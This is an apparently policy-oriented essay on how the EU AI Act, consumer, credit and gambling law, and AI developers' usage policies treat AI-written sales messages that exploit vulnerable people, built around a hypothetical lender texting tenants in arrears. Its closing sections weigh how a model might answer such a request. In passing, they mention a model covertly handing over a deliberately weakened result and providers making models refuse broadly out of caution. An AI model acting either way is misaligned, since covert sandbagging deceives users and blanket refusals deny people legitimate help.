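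The Commission accepts that a provider sometimes can do little more than give instructions and restrict certain uses. But it mainly has in mind the bans that depend on a very specific purpose, such as inferring employees' emotions at work, and its list of these does not include point (b). A provider should also act when it learns, for instance through a report or its own checks, that a particular customer is misusing its system, but the Commission does not want it to monitor all its customers' activities.

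A provider can easily foresee that some lenders will ask for exploitative pitches, but it usually cannot foresee which ones, so a single exploitative pitch written by its chatbot should not by itself put it in breach. Its defence would be much weaker if it had never tested how the chatbot responds to such requests, or if it had ignored reports about this lender.

It is less certain that the ban covers the message at all. Point (b) refers to an AI system that exploits vulnerabilities, and the lender could argue that its own staff did the exploiting when they picked the tenants and pressed send. Much depends on what it asked the chatbot to do:

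| The lender's use of AI | Does the AI system exploit the tenants? |
|---|---|
| Asks for a general loan advertisement, then sends it to people in arrears | Doubtful, because the text is not designed around their debts |
| Describes the arrears and asks for wording that plays on fear of eviction and hides the total cost | Probably, because the AI shapes the message to the vulnerability |
| Lets an AI agent find people in arrears, write to them and send the messages | Very likely |

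These are inferences from the Act and guidance, and a court might disagree. The strongest support for including the middle case comes from Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, which says the system need not communicate directly with the vulnerable person, as long as someone has designed or used it in a way that can exploit the vulnerability. The Act's definition of an AI system also includes software that generates content, and it would be strange if a company could escape the ban by having an employee copy and paste the text.

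The lender might add that the AI did not cause the harm because a human copywriter could have written the same text. This argument is weaker, because the Commission traces causation from the exploitation to the tenant's behaviour to the harm, and a regulator need not show that the AI outperformed a person. Oddly, though, the Act would not apply to the message if the copywriter had written it without AI.

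### How much harm is significant

The Act does not define "significant harm". The European Commission includes physical, psychological and financial harm. To judge whether harm is significant, it suggests considering the harm's severity, context, cumulative effects, scale and intensity, how vulnerable the affected people are, and whether the harm lasts or can be undone. A loss that is minor for most adults can be significant for a child or someone in poverty.

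Under the guidelines, the number of victims is relevant, but the effect on individuals must always be material and significant. This makes it hard to judge schemes that take a little from each of many people. Patrice Runner's psychic letters, for example, brought in about $135 per victim on average. If someone ran a similar scheme in Europe with AI, a single payment of that size might not qualify, but a confused pensioner's total payments over several years could, since cumulative effects count.

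The likelihood of harm raises a similar problem, because it depends on whether we consider one borrower or the whole campaign. Suppose that 2 in every 100 people who accept the lender's offer lose their homes because of it. Any one borrower will probably keep their home, but if the borrowers' risks are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 loses a home is about 98 percent. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen suggests asking whether harm is more likely than not if the exploitation continues, and the campaign as a whole would easily meet that test. The wording of point (b) supports looking at the whole campaign, because it requires significant harm to a person, not to most of the message's recipients.

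Providers and deployers are not responsible for harm from outside causes that they could not reasonably foresee. A lender could rely on this exception if a borrower defaulted because she unexpectedly fell ill. But if tenants were already behind on their rent, the lender could hardly claim that their failure to keep up with a second monthly payment was unforeseeable.

### Advertising and lawful persuasion

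According to the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation or exploitation. The Commission also allows companies to use a customer's age or finances as an input to an AI system. For example, a bank may do so when it offers loans if it complies with other EU law and designs the system to protect and support vulnerable customers.

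The Commission distinguishes persuasion from manipulation mainly by openness and respect for people's choices. Persuasion can appeal to emotions as well as reason, but gives people accurate and relevant information and lets them weigh it. Persuasion tends to benefit both sides, while manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. Obtaining consent and complying with other laws, such as data protection law, also count in a company's favour.

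The debt charity's text passes easily. The lender's text would come much closer to passing if it included the total cost and left out the false deadline.

In one of its criteria, the Commission describes persuasion as explaining the AI system's objectives and how it works. This makes sense for a chatbot but fits written advertisements badly, such as a text message that an employee drafted with AI and sent. Hardly any advertisers explain their writing software to readers, so most AI-written advertising would fail the criterion if it were a requirement. It is better understood as one sign of fair dealing.

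Compliance with other laws also does not rule out a breach, since a bookmaker with valid consent to email a gambler can still exploit him. The Commission considers a breach less likely when a company complies with those laws, which is reasonable as long as regulators do not take compliance as proof that no breach occurred.

An AI system can use subliminal techniques and still fall outside the bans if it does not cause significant harm. In one of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot uses such techniques to help people stop smoking. The bans do not cover it because temporary discomfort is not significant harm and the health benefits outweigh it. Many people would object to a machine influencing them in ways they could not perceive, even for their own good, but the bans would not prevent it in a case like this.

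### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaches Article 5 faces the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million. The Commission concludes that regulators should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are high and breaches seriously interfere with other people's freedoms.

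The guidelines also recommend a precautionary approach when it is uncertain whether vulnerable people might suffer significant harm. The two instructions are in tension. One way to reconcile them is to be strict about which groups and practices the ban covers, but cautious about the risk of harm once a practice clearly falls within it. This would help children and people with dementia, but not people made vulnerable by addiction or grief who fall outside the protected groups.

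National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. In its first review of the bans, in May 2026, the European Commission reported little practical experience with them so far, partly because the enforcement rules would not apply until 2 August that year. The Commission could therefore say little about how well point (b) works.

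For the same review, the Commission's staff examined 3,791 AI incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025, mostly in the media. About a fifth seemed to involve a practice that Article 5 might cover, or one close enough to warrant checking. The Commission thought that AI-assisted scams could breach points (a) or (b) if they caused significant financial harm, and said it would watch how national authorities interpret that threshold. It also plans to monitor AI in debt collection, particularly its effects on vulnerable consumers.

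Incident reports are likely to miss many exploitative sales messages. Someone who receives a loan offer by text usually cannot tell that AI wrote it, and the Act's labelling rules do not generally require the sender to say so. Those rules cover deepfakes, certain texts on matters of public interest, and chatbots, which must identify themselves as AI. A recipient who complains about the loan has no particular reason to do so under the AI Act. An authority might need the lender's prompts, mailing list and test results to find the breach.

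### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the AI Act but did not change the wording of points (a) and (b). The Official Journal of the European Union published it on 24 July 2026, and it has been in force since 27 July. It added two bans to Article 5, which have applied since 2 December. One covers AI that makes realistic sexual images or recordings of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material.

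In its May review, the Commission concluded that the old bans in points (a) and (b) do not cover AI that makes such images, because the system does not manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. However, the Commission had listed AI that generates child abuse material among the examples of serious harm under point (b) in its February 2025 guidelines. A company that relies on the guidelines therefore runs some risk that the Commission will change its mind.

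The new bans set out a provider's responsibility in much more detail than point (b) does. According to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider breaches them if it intended the system to make the banned material. It also breaches them if the system produces the material foreseeably and repeatedly, without significant technical changes, and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse that people observe or report. A deployer breaches the new bans only if it uses the system for the purpose of making such material.

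Under point (b), by contrast, a deployer can be liable for an effect it did not intend, and only the Commission's non-binding guidelines spell out the provider's duty to build safeguards. Copying the new rule into point (b) would clarify the provider's position, but the rule would be difficult to apply to persuasive text. A safety filter can often recognise a sexual image of a child from the image alone, but a truthful loan advertisement may be harmless on a website and exploitative when a lender sends it to people facing eviction. A filter that checks only the text could not reliably distinguish these uses.

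### Is the threshold too high?

The Future of Privacy Forum describes the threshold for both bans as high and some of the conditions as highly subjective. For example, it notes that significant harm is narrower than the "significant effect" that EU data protection law uses for automated decisions. Profiling voters might significantly affect them without doing them significant harm.

Significant harm may also be difficult to prove. The lender's repayment records show how many borrowers defaulted, while the tenant knows only what happened to her. The law could presume harm unless the lender produced records to disprove it, which would put the burden of proof on the party that can most easily meet it.

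The main argument for a high threshold is that Article 5 is a ban, with fines that could ruin a company, and other laws can deal with smaller harms. EU consumer law, for instance, prohibits misleading and aggressive sales practices without requiring significant harm. A lower threshold could also lead cautious providers to make their models refuse anything addressed to children, older people or people in debt. The models would then refuse to help the debt charity with its text, even though the rule is meant to stop the lender.

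This is a good reason to keep the requirement of significant harm, but it does not justify protecting people according to the kind of vulnerability they have. A man who loses his savings because an AI-written message exploited his grief is no better off than one who loses them because it exploited his age. Point (a) may protect the grieving man, but only if a regulator can also prove that the sender used a forbidden technique and that it impaired his decision. The Commission could settle much of the doubt about addiction by revising its guidelines. Protecting bereaved people would probably require amending the Act, because the Act itself lists the protected groups.

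## Consumer, credit and gambling law

Consumer law regulates what a business sends to consumers, however it was produced, so unlike the AI Act, it would apply to the lender's text message even if a human copywriter had written it. Most of these rules are older than language models. They protect some people whom the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities probably doesn't cover, such as the bereaved, and they usually require less proof of harm.

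### Whose judgement counts in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) bans businesses from treating consumers unfairly, including in advertising. Under its general test, a practice is unfair if it falls short of the care and honesty that people may reasonably expect in that trade and is likely to distort consumers' economic behaviour. Distorting their behaviour means impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they otherwise wouldn't have. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that a regulator has to show only that the practice is likely to do this, not that it changed what anyone bought.

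Courts normally apply the test to an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. That person would ignore a psychic's letter, so the directive adjusts the test in two ways. Article 5(2) makes the average member of a particular group the standard when a business directs a message at that group. Article 5(3) does the same for messages likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group who are particularly vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". It applies if the business could reasonably be expected to foresee the effect.

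Article 5(2) is the more useful rule for the lender's text because it doesn't list the reasons a group might be vulnerable. If a lender writes only to tenants in arrears, a court will judge the message by those tenants' standards. Article 5(3) matters more when a lender advertises to everyone and an advertising platform's software finds the people most likely to respond. Debt is not one of its three grounds for vulnerability, but the European Commission has interpreted them broadly. In its 2021 guidance, the Commission describes vulnerability as "dynamic and situational", according to the law firm Wiggin (2022).

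Both rules still rely on an average. Suppose a model writes a separate letter to each of a thousand pensioners, each playing on a different worry. The average pensioner might resist most of these letters, even though the model wrote each for the one person likely to give in. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the average consumer's perspective may not help with highly personalised messages, and *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication* finds that EU consumer law contains significant barriers to dealing with them. A court could define the group more narrowly, for instance as pensioners who fear losing their homes, but it could not narrow a group to one person. Ondrejová (2025) still considers the vulnerable-consumer test a necessary complement to the average-consumer model. The test at least prevents a business from defending a letter to confused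 people on the grounds that a careful reader would have seen through it.

### Banned whoever the reader is

The European Parliament and Council also listed 31 practices in 2005 that are unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator need not consider the audience at all. Several of them match messages to vulnerable people:

| Message | Listed practice |
|---|---|
| A loan offer that falsely "ends tonight" | Inventing a very short time limit to force a quick decision |
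| A bill for a warranty that a forgetful man never ordered | Sending a document that seeks payment and implies he ordered the product |
| A prize letter that asks for a fee | Announcing a prize that costs money to claim |
| An advertisement promising to reverse Alzheimer's disease | Falsely claiming that a product cures an illness |
| A betting system for gamblers who want their money back | Claiming that a product helps people win games of chance |

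These rules are the easiest for an AI model to follow, because it can usually recognise the problem from the draft and one or two facts about the offer. The lender's false deadline, for example, is illegal even if every tenant who reads it understands finance well.

The list also bans advertisements that directly urge children to buy something or to persuade their parents to buy it. Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this ban in 2013 to an advertisement for extras in the online game *Runes of Magic*. The advertisement told players to grab a bargain and improve their characters. The court decided that it addressed children partly because it combined the informal German word for "you" with slang that young people use. An advertisement can therefore address children through its style without mentioning their age, and a model asked for "a fun, youthful tone" could write one by accident.

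The ban covers only direct urging to buy. It does not cover a cartoon character who merely enjoys a chocolate bar, although young children may find that kind of persuasion harder to recognise than an instruction. A regulator would have to challenge it under the general test.

### Grief and the misfortune rule

The directive separately bans aggressive practices, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair people's freedom of choice. A court deciding whether a practice is aggressive must consider its timing and persistence. Under Article 9(c), it must also consider whether the business knew of and exploited a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgement".

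A recent death in the family fits that description. A funeral director who tells a widow that only the expensive coffin would show her love is exploiting a misfortune he knows about. Sudden debt or a frightening diagnosis could also qualify. Unlike the AI Act's ban, the rule does not depend on the person's age, disability or social position.

But Article 9(c) only lists a factor for the court to consider. The court must still find harassment, coercion or undue influence, and the directive defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power to apply pressure. In *Orange Polska* (2019), the EU Court of Justice explained that the pressure has to force the consumer's will in some way. The mason's truthful letter to the new widow might not count as aggressive, because a court could conclude that he took advantage of her grief without pressuring her.

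An Italian case shows how difficult it can be to use borrowers' need for money as grounds for finding a sales practice aggressive. In 2019 Italy's competition authority fined Compass Banca €4.7 million for selling loans together with unrelated insurance. The authority considered the conduct especially serious because people who ask for loans typically need money quickly. The bank appealed, and in 2024 the EU Court of Justice ruled that offering the two products together is not aggressive in itself. The court also accepted that cognitive biases can impair people's decisions, which leaves room to argue that a particular sales pitch exploited such a bias.

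### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would replace the 2005 directive and apply directly in every member state. It would carry over the existing bans and add rules on manipulative design, addictive features and personalised marketing. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that, despite its name, the act would also cover offline selling. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions on the proposal, so the 2005 directive still applies.

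According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would change the grounds for vulnerability in Article 5(3) to disability, age, credulity and any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. The last ground comes from the rule on aggressive practices. Grief or a debt crisis could then make someone a vulnerable consumer even if nobody had pressured them. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances as well as from belonging to a category.

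The proposed rules on personalisation are narrower. Article 12 would ban advertising based on profiling if it uses sensitive data, such as health records, or if the business knows with reasonable certainty that the reader is a minor. A bookmaker could not use a diagnosis of gambling disorder to choose who sees its adverts, but a lender could still use missed rent payments, because EU data protection law doesn't treat debt as sensitive data. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that Article 12 doesn't include it.

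Article 13 comes closer to covering the mason's case. It would prohibit a business from using profiling to set a personalised price in a way that is likely to cause harm, if it is reasonably certain that the customer is vulnerable. A mason who used software to identify new widows and charged them double would be at serious risk of breaching it, but one who found them by reading the death notices himself might argue that he had not profiled anyone.

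Neither article would require a business to collect more data to find out whether its customers are vulnerable. That protects privacy, but it also gives a business a reason not to find out. If the bookmaker's agent compared the customers it had picked with the rest, the company would have the knowledge that triggers these rules, so it might prefer an agent that never makes the comparison.

The Commission could fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover for widespread breaches in several countries. The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force. Tupikova (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act Covers Gambling, European Lotteries Object* that the proposal has no exclusion for gambling and that European Lotteries, a trade association, wants the legislators to add one. The Commission estimates that the proposal could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers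 a year, including wasted time, but Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that it leaves too much of the work of avoiding manipulation to users. Relying on users is especially weak protection for someone with dementia, who may not be able to find a setting or remember why it matters.

The EU has already passed stricter rules on credit. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive requires member states to ban advertisements that encourage people to borrow by suggesting that credit would improve their financial situation, according to the text reproduced by Lawplayer. Member states must apply the directive's measures from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). The lender would probably breach the ban if it told tenants that a loan would get their finances back on track, but perhaps not if it said only that they could have the money tomorrow.

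### The American test for abusive practices

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and banned unfair, deceptive and "abusive" practices in consumer finance. Its definition of "abusive" is the closest federal law comes to a general rule against exploitation. A practice is abusive if it meets any one of four criteria.

A persuasive message may *materially interfere with a consumer's ability to understand a term or condition*, for example by displaying a loan's monthly payment prominently and putting the total cost behind a link.

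It may *take unreasonable advantage of a consumer's lack of understanding of the material risks, costs or conditions*. Here the company need not have caused the misunderstanding. A lender could be liable for writing messages to profit from the gap in knowledge that the payday envelopes revealed, even if every statement in those messages was true.

It may *take unreasonable advantage of a consumer's inability to protect their own interests* in choosing or using a product. This clause matters most for vulnerable audiences, because people can understand an offer perfectly and still be unable to protect themselves from it. One example is a tenant with no savings and a court date on Monday.

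Finally, it may take unreasonable advantage of a consumer's reasonable reliance on the company to act in their interests, as an American firm that worked like Britain's debt packagers would.

None of the four requires proof that the company meant to exploit anyone or that the customer lost money. The last three depend mostly on the word "unreasonable", which the Act does not define. Nearly every lender knows more about its loans than its borrowers do, and Congress presumably did not mean to make that alone illegal. Reasonable people can therefore disagree about whether a lender breaks the law if it states its price clearly but advertises mainly to people who can't afford it.

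The Bureau used the definition against the payday lender ACE Cash Express in 2014. ACE's training manual told debt collectors to create a sense of urgency with people whose loans were overdue. A diagram in the manual showed a loop in which a customer runs out of money, fails to repay, hears from a collector and then applies for another loan. The Bureau found that ACE had used this artificial urgency to sell new loans, with new fees, to people who had already shown they could not repay, and concluded that it had taken unreasonable advantage of their inability to protect themselves. ACE agreed to pay $10 million, half of it in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. The company said an outside review had found that more than 96 percent of its collection calls met the relevant standards.

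The manual was powerful evidence because it connected the pressure to the borrowers' situation. If a lender asks a model to write messages that create urgency for people who have missed a payment, the prompt could be the same kind of evidence.

The Bureau has done much less since 2025. In April 2025 its leadership told staff to halve the number of examinations and focus on fraud with identifiable victims and measurable losses. In May it withdrew dozens of guidance documents, including its 2023 explanation of what counts as abusive, and in July Congress cut the maximum funding the Bureau can draw from the Federal Reserve by nearly half. In early 2026 courts were still considering whether the administration could dismiss most of the Bureau's employees. The statutory definition of "abusive" has not changed, though, and state attorneys general can enforce it themselves.

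The federal test also covers only financial products, so it does not apply to the bookmaker or the mason. New York's FAIR Business Practices Act, which took effect in February 2026, lets the state's attorney general sue over abusive practices in business generally. Its definition of "abusive" is modelled on Dodd-Frank's, so a mason in Buffalo who charged new widows double could be liable.

### Bills on AI and betting offers

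The SAFE Bet Act, which Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Paul Tonko introduced in 2024 and reintroduced in 2025, would set US federal standards for sports betting. It would prohibit betting companies from using AI to track what individuals bet or to create offers aimed at particular people. It would also restrict advertisements for bonus bets. Congress has not passed it.

Massachusetts already has a narrower rule. Its gaming commission's data privacy regulations, adopted in 2023, prevent betting companies from using a customer's data to promote bets or offers based on a period of inactivity, the customer's income or debts, or a medical condition. They also restrict the use of AI and similar systems that the company knows, or should expect, will make its platform more addictive. A marketing agent told to win back customers who had stopped betting would break the rule on inactivity,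 because it would target people based on how long they had been inactive.

The Massachusetts approach, which regulates the reason for choosing a customer, seems better designed than a rule against AI-targeted offers because it covers employees and AI agents alike. Under a rule limited to AI, a company could still send the same free bet to the same recovering gambler if an employee picked him from a spreadsheet, and companies would argue over which software counts as AI. The Massachusetts approach is harder to enforce, however, because one cannot tell from the offer itself why the customer received it.

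### Vulnerable consumers and gambling advertisements in Britain

In April 2025, Britain replaced its version of the EU directive with part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Act kept the basic structure but widened the definition of a vulnerable group. People can now be vulnerable because of their age, health, credulity or "the circumstances they are in". The new definition resembles the one in the FCA's guidance and already gives British consumers much of what the Digital Fairness Act would give Europeans.

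The Act also lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decide for itself whether a company has broken the rules and fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. Previously the CMA had to go to court. The CMA's *Unfair commercial practices guidance*, written for traders and their advisers, also covers new or more detailed bans on fake reviews and on "drip pricing", in which a company adds unavoidable charges after showing a low initial price.

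The advertising code is more specific about gambling, and few laws identify so precisely the states of mind that a message may not use. The code forbids gambling advertisements that exploit the susceptibilities or inexperience of children and other vulnerable people, or that suggest gambling can solve money worries or provide an escape from loneliness or depression.

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the industry-funded body that applies the code, can object to a few words in an otherwise acceptable offer. A Coral advertisement promised a free bet to people whose horse failed to finish a race, and invited them to have another go. In 2020 the ASA ruled that this invitation encouraged repetitive gambling and was irresponsible. The ASA objected to the wording, so Coral could presumably have described the same free bet differently. A copywriter or a model can easily follow such a rule,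 but the protection is limited because a gambler who has just lost may respond to a free bet however the company words it.

The Gambling Commission, which licenses betting companies, regulates who receives the offers. Since May 2025, customers have been able to choose which kinds of gambling a company may market to them and through which channels. Online companies must also stop marketing to customers who show strong indicators of harm. But each company defines those indicators in its own procedures, so it could set them too high to identify a customer like RTM.

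### Comparing the tests

| Rule | Who is protected | Does intent matter? | What must be shown | Can the writer be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive of 2005 | Consumers, judged by the group targeted or foreseeably affected | No, but the misfortune rule requires knowledge | A likely effect on a purchasing decision | Yes, if acting for the business |
| US test for abusive practices | Users of consumer financial products | No | Interference with understanding, or unreasonable advantage | Sometimes |
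| UK Act of 2024 | As in the EU, with circumstances added | Not generally | Usually a likely effect on a purchasing decision | Yes, if acting for the business |
| UK gambling advertising code | Everyone, especially minors and vulnerable people | No | An irresponsible message | Yes, but the gambling company answers for it too |

None of these rules requires "significant harm", as the AI Act does. Under the EU directive, a court can stop an advertisement before anyone has seen it, without proof of loss, intent or negligence. The lender is therefore much more likely to face legal action over its false deadline than over its use of AI.

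All four apply mainly to businesses with something to sell. A charity that wears down a forgetful donor with repeated appeals usually falls outside them, because a donation is not a purchase. Fraudsters are covered but have little reason to comply, since they are already breaking the criminal law.

The person who writes a message can share responsibility for it. The EU directive's definition of a trader includes anyone acting in the name of a business or on its behalf, which could cover a freelance copywriter or an advertising agency. The business that hires them is still responsible too. In 2017, for example, the ASA ruled against Ladbrokes, 888, Casumo and Sky Vegas over advertisements that their affiliates had published in the style of news stories. The advertisements described a man named William, deep in debt and with a seriously ill wife, whose luck changed at an online casino. The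 ASA held the gambling companies responsible, and Sky's parent company closed its affiliate programme that month.

An AI model is not a person and cannot be liable under any of these rules, but its developer might be. A developer that sells access to a general-purpose chatbot probably does not act on behalf of each lender that uses it, any more than the maker of a word processor does. Dodd-Frank reaches further in principle, because it covers anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial assistance to a violation. It also covers firms that provide a material service to a lender, though not those that only sell advertising space. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that digital marketing companies usually count as service providers if they help choose which consumers see an advertisement, but it withdrew that interpretation in 2025. A software company whose agent finds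 people in arrears, writes to them and sends the messages for a lender would still struggle to argue that it only supplied a tool.

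## Developers' rules and how models behave

The developer of a general-purpose chatbot is rarely liable when a lender uses it to write an exploitative text message, so whether the chatbot writes the message depends mostly on rules the developer chose. A usage policy lists what customers may not do, and the developer enforces it by looking for misuse and closing accounts. A behaviour specification, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude, describes how the model should respond, and the developer trains the model to follow it.

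### Anthropic's usage policy since 2023

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November 2026, bars customers from using Claude for "deceptive or abusive practices that exploit individuals". Anthropic mentions age, disability and social or economic situation as grounds of exploitation, and gives pyramid schemes, predatory lending and abusive debt collection as examples. Its rules do not ban any industry outright. A payday lender may therefore use Claude, but not for predatory lending, which Anthropic does not define.

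Anthropic used to rely more on rules about particular industries. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) prohibited multi-level marketing and using Anthropic's products to gamble or bet on sports, but had no rule about exploiting people's circumstances. Its *Usage Policy* (2024) added such a rule and also banned promoting payday loans and title loans (loans secured on the borrower's car).

| In force from | Loan marketing | Gambling | Exploiting people's circumstances |
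|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | No specific rule | No gambling or sports betting | No specific rule |
| June 2024 | No payday, title or similar loans "that exploit vulnerable individuals" | No specific rule | Banned on three grounds: age, disability, social or economic situation |
| November 2026 | No "predatory lending" | No specific rule | Banned, with the same three grounds as examples |

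The 2024 rule on loans could be read as covering every payday loan or only those that exploit vulnerable borrowers. The current wording suggests the narrower reading, which is better for honest lenders but leaves Anthropic, or Claude, to decide which loans are predatory.

The three grounds are almost word for word those in the EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic's version is broader because it does not require significant harm and does not limit the grounds to those three, so a message that exploits grief or addiction could breach it. But the practice still has to be deceptive or abusive. The mason's letter to a new widow is truthful, and whether charging her double is "abusive" is a matter of opinion.

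Some of Anthropic's other rules are easier to apply. Customers may not use Claude to send spam or to break the law. The ban on breaking the law rules out the lender's false deadline wherever consumer law forbids it. An AI agent that texts with tenants must tell them it is an AI, but an employee who pastes Claude's wording into a text message need not say that Claude wrote it.

The policy also has stricter requirements for "high-risk" recommendations, and these protect some audiences better than others. If a financial adviser uses Claude to recommend a particular annuity to a widow, a qualified person must review the recommendation first, and the adviser must tell her that AI produced it. Approving or pricing a loan also counts as high-risk, but advertising one does not appear to, even if the advertisement is written for a single tenant.

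According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the November changes clarify existing rules. A new section on deceptive campaigns covers both political and commercial ones, including fake reviews and networks of fake websites. Anthropic has also relaxed its political rules, which once banned nearly all campaign content. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that campaigns no longer face a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting.

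### What Claude's constitution adds

The usage policy is addressed to the lender. The constitution, by Askell and colleagues, is addressed to Claude and asks it to behave as a conscientious professional would, which includes not harming or deceiving third parties on behalf of the people it works for. A false deadline would deceive the tenants, so this standard counts against writing one.

Truthful pressure is harder to judge. Askell and colleagues want Claude to weigh how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it would affect, whether they consented, how vulnerable they are, and whether Claude would cause the harm directly or only help someone else cause it. The tenant's vulnerability and lack of consent are reasons against writing the lender's text. But Claude's contribution is indirect, because the lender decides whether to send the text and the tenant decides whether to borrow.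 The constitution also warns against refusing because of unlikely harms, assuming bad intent on thin evidence, and lecturing.

This approach can handle cases that nobody foresaw, such as the mason's letter, but it also means that neither the lender nor a tenants' group can predict from the constitution what Claude will do.

### OpenAI's stricter rule for politics

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lets models write persuasive political content for a broad audience, but forbids content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or demographic group for political purposes. It has no equally explicit rule for selling. The political rule would stop ChatGPT from writing a campaign leaflet that plays on the fears of elderly widows, but it would not cover a similar leaflet advertising burglar alarms to them.

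Political messages may be treated more strictly than commercial ones because elections affect everyone and a company accused of swinging one would be in serious trouble. But the difference is hard to justify by the harm to the reader, since a widow frightened into signing a five-year contract has usually lost more than one frightened into voting for the wrong councillor.

One of OpenAI's broadest commitments is not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation. It also tells its models not to help with illegal activity. But it relies mainly on service-wide monitoring and enforcement to deal with scams and spam, because the harm depends on how people later use the text. When a user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the request, the model is supposed to assume good intent and comply.

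OpenAI's usage policies, which customers agree to, include a general rule that covers commercial exploitation, but its more detailed instructions to the model have nothing as direct. The October 2025 policies bar customers from manipulating or deceiving people and from exploiting people's vulnerabilities, without listing what those vulnerabilities are. The 2024 policies named specific trades, as Anthropic did, and prohibited developers from facilitating payday lending or real-money gambling.

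OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, describes a version organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in practice, with the broadest commitments unchanged.

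Some of the new language in OpenAI's Model Spec could still matter to audiences. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. If "people" includes the tenants, a model has a reason to put the total cost in the lender's text, but if it means only the person giving instructions, supporting agency might mean writing whatever the lender wants. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and do not teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

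### Google and Meta

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, as revised in December 2024, forbids fraud, scams, spam and deceptive impersonation, but does not mention exploiting vulnerable people or predatory lending. In 2016, however, Google's advertising business stopped accepting advertisements for loans due within 60 days and, in the United States, for loans with an annual rate of 36 percent or more. The invented lender's loan, at 3 percent a month, would reach that limit, so Google would refuse to show an advertisement for it even though its AI policy would allow Gemini to write one.

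Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama 4 models (2025) bans fraud, spam, and unlawful or harmful conduct in providing credit, housing and other essential services. "Harmful" could cover a lawful but predatory loan, so Meta's rule as written is broader than Google's. But anyone can download Llama and run it on their own computer, where Meta cannot see their requests or suspend their account.

### Five ways to answer the lender

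Suppose that the lender asks for a text message to tenants in arrears, wants them to apply tonight, and has not mentioned the cost.

The model could comply, which would respect the lender's authority over its own marketing. A model is likely to do so if it assumes good intent and the request sounds routine. The tenants would then receive a message that contains an invented deadline and omits the total price.

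A model writing a loan message for a lender could ask what the loan costs so that it can include the price. OpenAI forbids models to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse, but asking for the price is different if the model would write something whatever the answer. If the answer decides whether the lender gets any help, the question is a disguised test of intent, and a model that follows OpenAI's rule should not ask it for that purpose.

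The model could write a fairer version, with the total cost, a way to cancel and no deadline. It should tell the lender what it changed. Askell and colleagues consider it dishonest for Claude to hand over a deliberately weakened result while pretending otherwise. In a similar example from OpenAI, a user asks for a roommate advertisement that excludes white people. The model openly declines to include the exclusion but writes the rest.

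The lender can put the false deadline back in ten seconds, so a fairer version helps most when the requester means well but had not thought about the problem, like someone who asks for "something that gets replies". A determined predator still gets a polished advertisement, but he has to add the false line himself, and the model has not given him the most effective wording for it.

Helping with part of a task makes sense if the harmful part is separate. For a loan offer, the model could explain the repayment schedule clearly and leave the sales pitch to the lender. Persuasive messages are often hard to divide this way, because a harmless opening line may be there to distract from the price. A requester can also get the parts from separate conversations and combine them.

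Refusal is the right response when no honest version of the message would serve the requester's purpose. Listing the price would not fix an advertisement for a fake Alzheimer's cure or a loan pitch whose stated aim is to reach confused pensioners before their families find out. Refusal has a greater downside when the requester is a licensed lender with a vague brief, because the next tool the lender tries may write in a high-pressure deadline without comment.

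The fairer version is the best default for the lender because it is the only one of the five that gives the tenants better information.

### Safe completions

OpenAI trains its models to prefer this middle ground. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method. OpenAI previously trained models to judge whether a request was acceptable, then either comply fully or refuse. This works for openly malicious requests but badly when the intent is unclear, because a model that guesses wrong will either fully help a criminal or refuse to help a nurse. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead evaluated the model's answers, training it to be as helpful as it can within the safety policy.

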